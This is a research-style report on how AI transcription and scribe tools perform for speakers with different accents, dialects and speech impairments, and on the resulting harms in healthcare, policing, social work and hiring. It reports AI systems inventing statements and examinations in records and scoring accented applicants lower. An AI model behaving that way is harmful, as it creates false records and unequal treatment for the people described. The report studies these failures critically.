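Few researchers have checked whether speakers with higher word error rates also get worse notes. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that most published evaluations of AI scribes covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. The few relevant studies have mixed results, and most scored only the transcript or only the note.

### The same consultations in different accents

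The most direct test is *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, a British simulation by Draper, Leake and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in BMJ Health & Care Informatics in 2026. Trained actors acted out GP consultations in a purpose-built lab, and one AI scribe drafted a note from each recording. The researchers compared the notes with hand-checked transcripts and counted omissions, factual mistakes and invented text.

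To vary the accent without changing the words, the researchers turned the checked transcripts into scripts and had software read them aloud. The synthetic voices had American, Chinese, Indian, Irish or Scottish accents, and the comparison was a neutral synthetic voice. In each accented recording, either the patient or the doctor had the accent and the other speaker had the neutral voice. People with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents also recorded the patient's part. There were 70 consultations in all, based on five scenarios.

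The number of errors in the notes did not differ significantly by the patient's accent (p = 0.851) or the doctor's (p = 0.98). If accent made no difference, chance alone would produce variation at least this large about 85% of the time for patients' accents and 98% for doctors'. Most errors were omissions, and the medians were highest, at three per note, for doctors with Chinese and Indian accents.

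The transcripts did contain accent-related errors. The software mixed up short function words, replaced rare words and names, and got final sounds wrong in ways that affected negation. Since the notes were about equally good, the summariser may have repaired many of these errors or left them out.

But the test was small, with about five notes per accent in each role. If notes for the neutral voice average two errors and the counts vary only by chance, a test of this size would reliably detect an effect only if the accent raised the average to about five errors. An increase to 3.7 would match the ratio between Black and white speakers' error rates in the 2020 audit by Koenecke and colleagues, and the test would miss it about two times in three. The results make a very large accent effect unlikely for this scribe, but they are compatible with one as large as the gaps in speech recognition.

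Synthetic voices probably also made the task easier. The researchers chose voices that were easy to understand, and a script read by software has no mumbling, false starts or interruptions. Error counts were similar for the human and synthetic accents, which is somewhat reassuring, though the comparison used few recordings. Like any same-script test, this one also doesn't measure the effects of dialect.

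Draper and colleagues found a clear difference in transcripts for speech impairments. There were no notes to score because the public recordings they used, which covered five kinds of impairment, were not medical conversations. The software recognised nearly all the words of people with cleft palate or vowel disorders. It did far worse for people with phonological impairment (p < 0.001), who make consistent patterns of sound errors, such as replacing one consonant with another. A summariser would have much less accurate transcripts to work from for these patients, but the study did not measure how much worse their notes would be.

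### Correcting the transcript first

Some developers have a language model correct the transcript before anyone summarises it. In *Accents Still Confuse AI*, Fatapour and colleagues tested Whisper and a variant, WhisperX, on clinical texts spoken by native and non-native English speakers. Both systems made significantly more errors for the non-native speakers, but correcting the transcripts with GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy.

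If that result held generally, the accent gap would be cheap to fix. However, a language model can correct everyone's transcripts, and the gap shrinks only if it helps the badly served group more. Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, tested this on 191 simulated medical consultations from Nigeria, the UK and the US. They transcribed the recordings with several systems and had Gemini 1.5 Pro correct the results. The table gives the word error rates before and after correction for four of the systems:

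| Recogniser | Nigeria | UK | US | Gap, Nigeria and US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.2% → 8.5% | 13.2 → 15.4 points |
| NVIDIA Canary | 24.1% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% | 9.2 → 11.2 points |
| Soniox | 17.5% → 16.3% | 12.0% → 11.7% | 8.1% → 8.3% | 9.4 → 8.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% | 4.0 → 3.1 points |

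Correction helped every group on the two weaker systems, but it helped American speakers most, so the gap widened. On Azure, the Nigerian error rate rose from 1.9 to 2.8 times the American rate. On the strongest system, the gap narrowed only because correction made every group's transcripts worse, and the American transcripts worsened most.

The researchers' analysis of medical terms suggests part of the reason. In Canary's transcripts, Gemini fixed about two-thirds of the wrong medical terms that were within a few letters of the right one, with about equal success for all three countries. But these near misses made up 79% of the wrong terms in the American recordings and 68% in the Nigerian ones. Without the audio, a language model has little chance of recovering the right term when the transcribed word looks nothing like it.

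The gap was also much larger for medical terms than for words in general. Averaged over the systems, the word error rate was 17.2% for the Nigerian consultations and 8.7% for the American ones, a ratio of 2. For medical terms alone, the rates were 23.8% and 4.5%, a ratio of more than 5. If this pattern is typical, the extra errors fall heavily on the words that matter in a note, and the word error rate understates the disadvantage. Zolnoori and colleagues found the opposite pattern between Black and white patients in New York, though on only 21 medical terms.

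The comparison between countries is rough. Nigerian medical professionals acted the Nigerian consultations, many of them about obstetrics or infections, while senior medical students and resident doctors acted the American ones, about half of them about breathing problems. The effect of correction within each country is more reliable, because it was measured on the same recordings. Both studies used language models that are now about two years old, and newer ones would probably correct more errors.

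Correcting a transcript can also hide the errors that remain, as smoothing the wording of a note does. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* warns that clinicians may overlook mistakes such as "upper left canine" for "upper right canine" once a model has made the grammar almost perfect.

One small study, *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Kaiyrbekov, Dobbins and Mooney, 2025), measured the accuracy of both the transcripts and the survey answers that GPT-4o extracted from them. An AI agent phoned five native and three non-native speakers of English, and each completed a health survey five times, playing a different invented person each time. The word error rate was 9.6% for the non-native speakers and 6.4% for the native speakers, but GPT-4o's answers, about 98% accurate overall, were slightly more accurate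 for the non-native speakers.

So a recognition gap can disappear in the finished product. This is more likely here than in a medical note, because every question had a numeric answer or a fixed set of choices, and GPT-4o only had to match a flawed transcript to one of them. A patient's account of his symptoms has no fixed set of possible answers. The study also included only three non-native speakers, too few to represent anyone else, and like the other participants, they came mostly from the researchers' own group.

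### What doctors have noticed

Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 535 consultations with twelve Dutch GPs, about half before the GPs had an AI scribe and half after. In interviews, the GPs reported that the drafts tended to be worse when a patient switched between languages, and also for follow-up visits, phone calls, visits with several people in the room and visits about several complaints.

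This is useful evidence from people who had to correct the drafts, but the researchers did not compare notes for patients who switched languages with notes for those who didn't, and they had no reference notes to score any of them against. A researcher counted the relevant clinical facts in each note and found about 20% fewer physical findings and measurements in notes made with the scribe, even after the GPs' edits. The researchers didn't break these counts down by group.

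The study also reports no differences by age, ethnic background or education in whether patients felt uncomfortable discussing sensitive subjects with the scribe running. This finding comes from interviews with 48 patients, mostly well-educated people with a Western background, and the researchers left out a few patients because of a language barrier. The study therefore supports a suspicion about language switching but doesn't show whether note quality depends on age, ethnic background or education.

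Several clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also attributed wrong medical terms in their drafts to accents or unclear audio. A clinician who sees a wrong drug name after talking to a patient with a strong accent will naturally blame the accent, but she can't know whether the scribe would have made the same mistake with someone else.

### African-accented consultations

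People who say that accents make summaries worse often have studies like *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) in mind. It includes 20 simulated medical consultations, played by medical professionals and others familiar with clinical role-play. Nine language models summarised each consultation twice, once from a human transcript and once from Whisper's. OpenAI's o1 model then scored the summaries on six qualities, including whether they got the diagnosis right and avoided false information.

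Seven of the nine models scored lower when they worked from Whisper's transcripts. One of the Llama models fell the most, by seven points out of 100, while Microsoft's Phi-3 improved by three. The average fall across all nine was about two points. That is small given that Whisper got 24% of the words wrong, though a general score like this one can fail to reflect a wrong drug name.

The study has no comparison group for the summaries, because all the speakers had African accents. The fall in scores therefore shows that transcription errors made the summaries worse, but not that they affected these speakers more than others. For speech recognition, the researchers found error rates 5 to 20 points higher than others had reported for mainly non-African speakers, but those comparison figures came from business meetings, earnings calls and parliamentary speeches. If the researchers had summarised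 American consultations in the same way, those scores might have fallen by one point or by two, and only the difference between the two falls would be a gap between groups.

### Eleven scribes and five recordings

In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues published a larger comparison in the Annals of Internal Medicine. They recorded five simulated primary care visits and gave the audio to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the university's announcement. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were which, scored them on ten qualities for a maximum of 50 points. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a repost of a press report, gives the scores:

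| Case | Recording | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | No added difficulty | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy visit | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

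The differences were smallest in the two accented cases, and neither was statistically significant. The AI scribes also scored highest in those cases. Someone who took the table literally would conclude that an accent improves an AI scribe's notes.

A better explanation is that the cases differed in many ways besides accent. The study had one recording of each case, so the pharmacy visit always had an accented patient and the heart failure visit never did. Perhaps a pharmacy visit is easier to write up because it covers a list of drugs, or the actors in that recording spoke slowly. Testing eleven scribes doesn't solve this problem, because they all worked from the same recordings. More scribes would make each recording's score more precise without adding information about accents.

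The human notes help a little, since they show how hard each case was for people. But the clinicians listened to the same accented voices and may have misheard them too. If the accent lowered the human and AI scores by the same amount, the gap between the scores would stay the same, and the patient would still get a worse note. To isolate the effect of the accent, the researchers would have needed a second recording of the pharmacy visit, with the same words spoken by a patient without that accent.

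The study wasn't designed to do this, but its general result is still useful. The AI drafts were worse even when no difficulty was added, and background noise hurt them much more than anything else did. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for specific vendors, so a hospital can't use the study to find out whether its own scribe performs poorly with accents.

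*Afrispeech-Dialog* also had clinicians rate summaries blind, and the better language models beat the human experts (67% for GPT-4o, 55% for the experts). Those models worked from accurate human transcripts, whereas Reddy's scribes worked from audio, some of it poor. The two studies also used different scoring and different human writers, but the contrast is consistent with much of a scribe's difficulty arising before it writes the summary.

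### Unequal summaries of correct text

Two studies outside medicine suggest that a summariser can treat some people worse than others even when it works from correct text.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarise debates in the European Parliament. They extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with the speech. All five models represented people who spoke in languages other than English less faithfully. The models also tended to omit speeches from the middle of a debate, and represented left-of-centre parties better.

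Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't help. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results reduced the bias against speeches in the middle of the debate, but the differences between languages and parties persisted.

The models had to translate as well as summarise, so the result is weak evidence about patients who speak English with an accent. It's more relevant to patients who switch between languages, the group the Dutch GPs worried about. Perhaps part of what the GPs noticed would remain even with a perfect transcript.

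In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) compared summaries of interviews with the interviews themselves, in which 154 Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. They measured how much of each person's own wording survived and whether the summary changed the emotional tone, and found both race and gender biases in these changes.

Two of their examples show how much a summary can distort without misreporting any event. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few good experiences of white people, and a summary attributed a "hatred for white people" to the interviewee. A man described early success at school, then addiction connected to his family, and a summary reduced this to a life that had always revolved around addiction. In a clinical note, either sentence would appear in the social history, where the next doctor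 would read it before meeting the patient.

The measured differences are harder to interpret than the examples. People in different groups told different stories, and some stories may be harder to shorten. Comparing each summary with its own interview reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study also didn't separate the effects of dialect from those of subject matter, and it used long, emotional interviews rather than ten-minute visits.

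*Beyond Time Saved* cites research showing that clinicians' own notes are more likely to describe minority patients in stigmatising terms, so human notes aren't a neutral standard either. An AI scribe could write worse notes for some groups and still be less unequal than doctors writing their own, or it could add recognition errors to the existing bias.

### A study that would settle the question

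Researchers could separate these possibilities with a design that combines parts of the existing studies. They would recruit real speakers from two groups, for example people who learned English first and people who learned it second, and have them play the same patients with the same doctor, room and microphone. Each person would play the visit twice, once reading a script and once answering in their own words from a card of facts. The scripted version would isolate accent, and the unscripted one would add grammar, vocabulary and hesitations.

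The researchers would then score the transcript and the note for every visit, counting consequential errors against a list of facts fixed in advance. They would also have the same summariser write a second note from a transcript that people had corrected by hand. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Consequential errors per note | Second-language speakers | First-language speakers | Gap |
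|---|---|---|---|
| Note from the scribe's transcript | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Note from the corrected transcript | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Here the second-language speakers get one more error per note. With corrected transcripts the gap would still be 0.2, so the summariser accounts for that part and recognition for the other 0.8. A hospital with these results should look for a better recogniser. If the gap were still 0.8 with corrected transcripts, a better recogniser would do little to close it, and the developer would need to change the summariser or its instructions.

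The study would also have to score the note again after the doctor edited it. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow quoted by The Hospitalist, pointed out that Reddy and colleagues had not tested edited notes, the versions that go into a patient's record.

The number of speakers matters more than the number of scribes. If errors varied only by chance, it would take about 40 speakers in each group to detect a difference between 2 and 3 errors per note, and about 140 to detect a difference between 2 and 2.5. Speakers also differ from one another, so these are minimums. About 600 people were recruited for Fair-speech, so a study on this scale is feasible. The main expense would be paying clinicians to check hundreds of notes.

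## Who is harmed by the errors, and how

Even that study wouldn't track what happened after the note was finished, and a worse note doesn't always harm anyone. An error is a mismatch between what someone said and what the transcript or note contains, while a harm is a person's loss of something such as time, money, health, liberty or dignity.

Suppose a transcription error puts "pain since last Monday" in the note of a man with stomach pain. If the doctor notices before signing, she spends half a minute correcting it and the patient is unharmed. If a specialist relies on the note and books an endoscopy the patient doesn't need, he loses a day and undergoes an invasive procedure. If nobody opens the note after the visit, the error does no harm at first, though an insurer might still read it three years later.

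People can also be harmed when the system makes no errors. A woman may get a perfect transcript because she spoke slowly and in an accent that isn't hers for the whole visit. In an audit of word error rates, her visit would count as a success.

### Four kinds of harm

The harms that researchers have documented or suspect are mostly of four kinds. The first is a worse decision, when a doctor, employer or court treats the speaker wrongly because of what the software produced. The second is worse service, when the speaker gets less help from a product than other people do. The third is the work of being understood, which includes repeating oneself, changing one's speech, and checking and correcting the result. The fourth is a false record, a wrong statement that later readers trust. A false record can lead to a worse decision, but it is listed separately because one entry can affect many decisions,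 and the speaker may have to dispute it before any of them goes wrong.

Nobody seems to have added up the costs, so the table below is mostly reasoning about who would pay them:

| Harm | Speaker | Reviewing worker | Institution | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse decision | Loses a job, a treatment or a court case | May take the blame | Rejects a good applicant or treats the wrong problem, and may face a claim | Little, unless a customer leaves or sues |
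| Worse service | Gets less help, or gives up | Deals with the people the software failed | Needs more staff than it planned for | Loses some users |
| Work of being understood | Repeats, slows down, changes dialect | Checks and corrects | Pays for the staff time, if anyone counts it | Little |
| False record | Has to discover it and disprove it | May face professional or legal consequences | Bases later decisions on wrong facts | Little, particularly after the customer deletes the audio |

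The people who choose these systems, such as hospital managers and chief constables, seldom depend on transcripts of their own words. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, observe that management and technical teams usually drive decisions about police AI, and that the communities most affected rarely take part.

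Buyers also tend to measure the benefits they receive themselves. According to Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, assessments of these tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. Suppose a council's tool saves 15 minutes on each of 90 visits but adds 5 minutes to each of another ten, because the software made errors with those families' accents and the social worker had to rewrite the notes. The average saving is 13 minutes a visit. A manager who sees only that average would renew the contract, perhaps rightly, but would have no reason to ask the vendor for better speech recognition.

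The vendor could probably fix the problem most cheaply, because one repair would reach every customer, but it has less reason to do so if its customers can't see the errors or don't pay for them. In an Associated Press investigation into invented text in Whisper's transcripts, republished by Fortune (2024), former OpenAI engineer William Saunders said the flaw seemed solvable if the company was willing to prioritise it. OpenAI replied that it continually studies how to reduce such text and uses feedback in its updates. The pressure in that case came from outside experts and former employees, who can't test every product.

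### The work of being understood

The best evidence of harm to speakers comes from voice assistants and dictation, where people see the mistakes as they happen. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a diary for two weeks, recording short videos and answering questions about their experiences, including times when the software failed.

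Twenty-eight of the 30 participants (93%) said they had changed the way they spoke to get better results. About three-quarters felt frustrated after errors, half felt angry and more than a third felt anxious. Some did the task by hand, because correcting a dictated message took as long as typing it. One participant's message came out meaning the opposite of what they meant, which wasted a lot of someone else's time.

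These percentages don't describe African American users in general, and the study is much better evidence of what the burden is like than of how many people experience it. The researchers chose the 30 participants from 1,865 people who answered a screening survey, and accepted only those who had experienced errors and believed that the way they spoke was the cause, so it is unsurprising that many had changed their speech. Even in this group, people disagreed about whether race was the reason they had to adapt. Fifteen of 28 agreed that they had to adapt because the technology didn't understand people from their racial group, while eight strongly disagreed.

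For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Siyu Liang and Alicia Beckford Wassink put similar questions to a larger and more varied group. Between 2023 and 2025, their team interviewed or surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. All described themselves as speakers of underrepresented dialects, and all used voice technology regularly. When it failed them, they coped in these ways:

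| Response to errors | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Repeated themselves | 82.8% |
| Spoke louder | 72.9% |
| Slowed down | 71.3% |
| Did the task by hand | 69.0% |
| Stopped using the technology | 49.8% |
| Imitated the assistant's own way of speaking | 26.5% |
| Asked someone else to do it | 21.9% |

The figures for speaking louder, slowing down and doing the task by hand leave out Atlanta, where the questionnaire was slightly different. In Tucson, where most participants were Native American, 80% said they had stopped using the technology. They had also reported using voice technology regularly, so they can't all have given it up for good. Many had probably abandoned one product or given up on a particular occasion. Even so, people who stop using a product lose whatever help it offers, and any later test of its users leaves them out.

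The open-ended answers suggest a harm that counting repetitions would not capture. Many participants blamed themselves even though they understood that developers hadn't built the systems with them in mind. A participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Another, on the Gulf Coast, described putting on a "white voice" to get an immediate response from Siri.

The study has no comparison group, which limits what can be concluded from the first few rows of the table. Speakers of mainstream American English also repeat themselves to their phones, so the extra burden is an unknown part of the 82.8%. The self-blame and dialect switching are harder to explain as ordinary frustration with a device.

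Three-quarters of participants also said they would give voice samples to improve the software, and 63.3% said they would pay for a version that understood them better. People often overstate what they would pay when asked hypothetically, but it is striking that so many would pay extra for something other customers already get. One Atlanta participant was willing to contribute voice samples but expected compensation.

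### Errors the speaker never sees

People can repeat themselves when a phone mishears them, but patients, job applicants and crime victims usually don't see what the software wrote. If it drops the word "not" from what they said, nothing alerts them at the time.

A speaker may see the result later, but often only the decision and not the reasons for it. A rejected applicant gets an email and can't tell whether the software misheard her answers or someone else was better. Even a patient who reads her own note sees the summariser's wording, and may not remember exactly what she said. She also can't compare her note with those of patients who speak differently, so a pattern across a hundred patients looks to each of them like an isolated mistake.

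A low number of complaints is weak evidence that the errors do little harm, because the people most likely to know about a mistake are the workers who check the output, and each of them sees only their own cases.

### Medical records

In medicine, researchers have shown the early steps from recognition errors to harm. Recognisers make more errors for some groups of patients, and errors appear in draft notes, as when the name of a Dutch heart drug became "no fun". The evidence that drafts are worse for particular groups is mixed. Clinicians spend time correcting drafts, but nobody has measured how that time varies with patients' accents.

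The later steps from recognition error to patient harm are inferred. To show that unequal recognition harms patients, researchers would need signed notes that still contained the errors, decisions that relied on those errors, and evidence that the decisions were worse and that this happened more often to one group. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that mishearing can lead to a misdiagnosis. That is plausible, but the article doesn't describe a case.

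The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance. If transcription errors led to a wrong decision in one visit in 200 for one group of patients and one in 100 for another, researchers would need about 4,700 visits from each group to detect the difference reliably. They would also have to trace each wrong decision back to a recording that the hospital may have deleted. A doubled risk could therefore go undetected for years.

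Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on malpractice and speech recognition as evidence that recognition errors can harm patients. Hospitals at that time used speech recognition mostly for notes dictated by doctors, so patients bore the harm from errors in transcribing their doctors' speech. Software that handles a doctor's accent badly could therefore disadvantage all her patients, whatever their own accents.

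Even a rare harm could affect many people. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the British Christian charity CARE, 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through one digital platform, Accurx, though not all will use it.

### Police and court records

Transcription errors in police records can be very hard to notice, and the people described in those records often have good reason to dispute them. Harrington and colleagues found that, in their transcripts of young British men, 26.5% of the wrong words made sense in context and sounded like what was said, but changed the meaning. Their totals imply roughly 210 such errors in 65 minutes of speech, or about three a minute. For example, the software changed "I did look at that" to "I didn't look at that". In 17 places it changed only a pronoun, as when "both of us" became "both of you". Many of these changes would be trivial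 in practice, but a wrong pronoun in a witness statement can change who is recorded as having been at the scene.

Police forces already rely on such transcripts. The 2025 paper *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* describes a system that drafts case reports from imperfect speech recognition. It reports a pilot with 326 agencies, calls the early feedback promising, and credits the system with safeguarding suspects' rights. Officers' feedback can show whether the software saves them time, but it can't establish how the software affects suspects.

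Tests on simulated police speech have found unequal recognition but have not measured the harm it causes. *FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 300 hours of such speech from over 2,300 native English speakers and used it to compare twelve recognisers. Several of its authors worked for the body-camera company Axon. Some recognisers performed significantly more evenly across demographic groups than others, and background noise reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others. The participants were volunteers reading scripts or describing imaginary incidents, and no real cases depended on the results.

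*Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that Whisper did well on real footage of routine traffic stops, but repeated phrases and missed key details in chaotic scenes. Those scenes are the most likely to end in a complaint or a prosecution. The analysis covered 20 transcripts and didn't compare accents, so any claim that police reports harm some speakers more than others still rests on combining separate findings.

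People who might be harmed have views about which uses are acceptable. Jorgensen and colleagues asked 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to discuss 13 uses of AI, with an explicit focus on racial bias. Of the five groups that rated the transcription and translation of victims' calls, statements and interviews, one called it low risk, three medium risk and one unacceptable. Participants were more comfortable with using it on recordings that wouldn't serve as evidence than on emergency calls or material for court. They also wanted victims to be able to stop the recording and go back, which would let speakers catch some errors in time to correct them. One worksheet included the question, "who takes ownership of ensuring that [the transcript] is correct?"

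The workshop shows what worried a group of people already engaged with racial bias in policing, but not how often harm occurs. In March 2026, Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for Black people. A force that measured its transcription errors by group could likewise act on any disparities it found.

A false record can be difficult to disprove in court. Legal Futures' *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* discusses cases in which an English council asks a court to take a child into care. If the council's evidence includes a note that a parent had suicidal thoughts, and the parent denies having said so, the court needs the recording to decide who is right. If the audio has been deleted, the parent may be unable to show that the note is false. Deletion also harms the council's case,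 because a parent could deny an accurate note and the council could not prove her wrong.

Human records aren't a perfect standard either. Mengesha and colleagues cite research on dialect discrimination that includes an experiment on how accurately American court reporters transcribe African American English. A fair comparison would test the software against those reporters.

### Social work

The false note about suicidal thoughts is based on a real error. For *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish councils in 2025. The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a worker whose tool "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" although the client had never mentioned it. The worker caught the mistake before it reached the case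 note. Another worker said the transcripts often contained "gibberish".

CARE's account is stronger, and refers to such warnings in official records. The worker describes a near miss in which an invented statement had to be removed, but the quotation doesn't show that a client was harmed. It's reasonable to infer that busier colleagues have missed similar errors, but we can't tell from interviews how many they missed, or whether these errors are more common for clients with particular accents.

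The harms to workers are better documented. They have to check the drafts, and BASW reports that they could face professional or legal consequences for the software's inaccuracies. Eichler reports no clear consensus among interviewees on who was responsible for oversight. CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law, says the tools shift workload, risk and accountability as well as speeding up notes. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) still thinks the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, provided someone reviews the output properly.

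A perfect transcript wouldn't remove every harm in this setting. The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that when Google's Gemma model generated and summarised case notes, it played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's. Councils use such notes to decide how much care somebody gets, so a milder description could mean less help. That effect on care is an inference, and the study concerns gender and written text rather than speech.

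### Job interviews

According to Allison Koenecke, who led the 2020 audit of speech recognition, many large American companies use HireVue, which transcribes and scores recorded interview answers. She told Axios that employers can use the results to decide who gets another interview or a job. HireVue's chief science officer replied that its assessments consider only job-related skills, not race or background. That may well be true of the scoring rules, but an applicant would still score lower if the transcript lost the words that showed her skill.

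It is not known whether that happens often. Showing it would require the recordings, transcripts, scores and employers' decisions for the same applicants. Researchers have come closer to that kind of evidence with a hiring tool that doesn't depend on speech recognition. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of real applications assessed through the platform pymetrics. If Asian applicants had advanced at the same rate as the most successful racial group for each position, about 29,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

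Earlier audits had missed the disparity because they pooled results across jobs. Suppose 100 Asian and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. For one job, 40 Asian and 60 white applicants advance, and for the other, 60 Asian and 40 white applicants advance. The pooled rates are equal, although the first job's assessment clearly favours white applicants. The 29,000 figure is limited because it adds up the shortfalls without subtracting the surpluses from jobs where Asian applicants did best. Counted this way, white applicants in the example would have a shortfall too, but the study found that Asian applicants had the largest total shortfall.

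A recruiter who makes the final choice may not correct a biased score. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated language models and tended to follow the models' preferences. The experiment shows how a biased score can lead to a worse decision, though its recommendations were simulated and didn't depend on speech.

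### Accurate transcripts, unequal scores

A different University of Washington study, presented in 2026 at EMNLP, a major language technology conference, suggests that equalising error rates may not solve the problem. It tested four audio models, which process sound directly and can judge an answer without a separate transcript, on recordings of people reading the same scripts. The models transcribed the Chinese- and Nigerian-accented recordings accurately but still gave them lower scores. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers higher in simulated interviews and tests.

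The words were the same and the models could recover them, so recognition errors can't explain the lower scores. Something about the sound must have affected the judgement, which means equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment.

Even in an exam in spoken English, where pronunciation may be a legitimate part of the test, examiners usually care whether a listener can understand the speaker. An accurate transcript is good evidence that the speech was intelligible to the models. There is even less reason to judge pronunciation in a job interview, where an employer wants to know what the applicant would do about an angry customer.

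The harm to real applicants remains an inference, because the scores came from an experiment and no one lost a job. But the effect wouldn't have to be large to matter. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, an employer who interviews everyone scoring at least 80 will interview about 16% of them. If an accent lowers every score by 3 points, fewer than 10% of applicants with that accent will get an interview.

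Other tests of audio models suggest that the size of the effect depends on the task. In *VIBE* (2026), accent affected models most when they gave advice (a bias score of 8.25) and least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). The models that were most biased on one set of recordings also tended to be most biased on another, so the pattern isn't limited to a few voices. By contrast, in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a Voxtral model answered between 78.75% and 80.5% of English quiz questions correctly for American, British and Indian voices. Scoring an interview leaves a model more room for judgement than answering a quiz question that has a right answer.

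The evidence on worse service is weaker. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared models' answers to the same words spoken in six accents. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful answers to a Southern British accent and its least helpful to an Eastern European one, a difference of 0.59 points on the judge's scale. The spread was only 0.14 for the best model, Qwen3-Omni. When a language model ranked the answers against each other, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The answers were about equally polite across accents, so a person who got poorer advice would have little reason to suspect it.

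An employer could keep the accent from the scorer by passing on only a transcript of each answer. Transcription reintroduces recognition errors, which may affect the same applicants. An accurate transcript also preserves dialect, including phrases such as "they was". Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study which found that language models can associate English dialects with different stereotypes. Rewriting every answer in standard English would hide the dialect but, like summarising, could change what the applicant meant.

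## What human reviewers catch and miss

Most organisations that use these tools count on a person to correct the output before anyone relies on it. The protection this gives depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of consequential errors that she finds in what she checks:

Catch rate = consequential errors found ÷ consequential errors present

If a note has five consequential errors and the doctor corrects three, her catch rate is 60% and the residual error is two. The errors she missed are harder to count than the ones she corrected, because somebody else has to find them and people disagree about what should count as an error.

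Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much that disagreement matters. They ran 142 consultations, most of them acted, through three commercial AI scribes. An AI model flagged possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, then that model and one from another developer tried to refute them. On a sample of the flagged errors, one model upheld 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A doctor who corrected 20 errors would have a catch rate of 80% if a strict standard yielded 25 errors, and 20% if a lenient one yielded 100.

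The strict standard was probably too strict. Two clinicians who checked samples agreed with 32 of the 33 errors accepted under it, but one of them also judged nine rejected errors to be genuine.

### What each reviewer can check against

A doctor who was in the room can compare a note with her memory of the visit, and a transcriber can compare a transcript with the recording. A specialist or manager who has only the text can judge little more than whether it makes sense. In the invented visit by the man with stomach pain and his daughter, they would have different chances of finding an error:

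| Error | Doctor who was there | Transcriber with the recording | Reader with only the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software drops "not" from his answer about the pain | Finds it if she remembers the answer | Finds it by listening | Finds it only if another line contradicts it |
| The note leaves out his wince | Finds it if she notices the gap | Cannot hear a wince | Has no sign of it |
| The note gives the daughter's ulcer to her father | Probably finds it | Can usually tell the voices apart | Has little reason to doubt it |
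| The note adds an examination that never happened | Finds it if she reads that section | May notice that nobody mentions one | Has little reason to doubt it |

Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. During one of these calls, the clinician had said aloud that an examination wasn't possible.

A reader with both the transcript and the note can also find statements that the summariser added. Rebecca Andrews, a physician interviewed for TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, had a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The AI scribe recorded that she was vegetarian. Anyone with the transcript could see that she hadn't said so, but a specialist with only the note would probably believe it.

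Clinicians also add information that no recording contains. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of 30,000 anonymised encounters, estimates that more than 45% of notes contain at least one "ungrounded" edit, a change with no basis in the material available to the scribe. The estimate is rough because it relies on a manual check of only 20 notes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half, but even a third would mean that clinicians regularly add information a transcriber couldn't.

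### Dictated notes and professional transcribers

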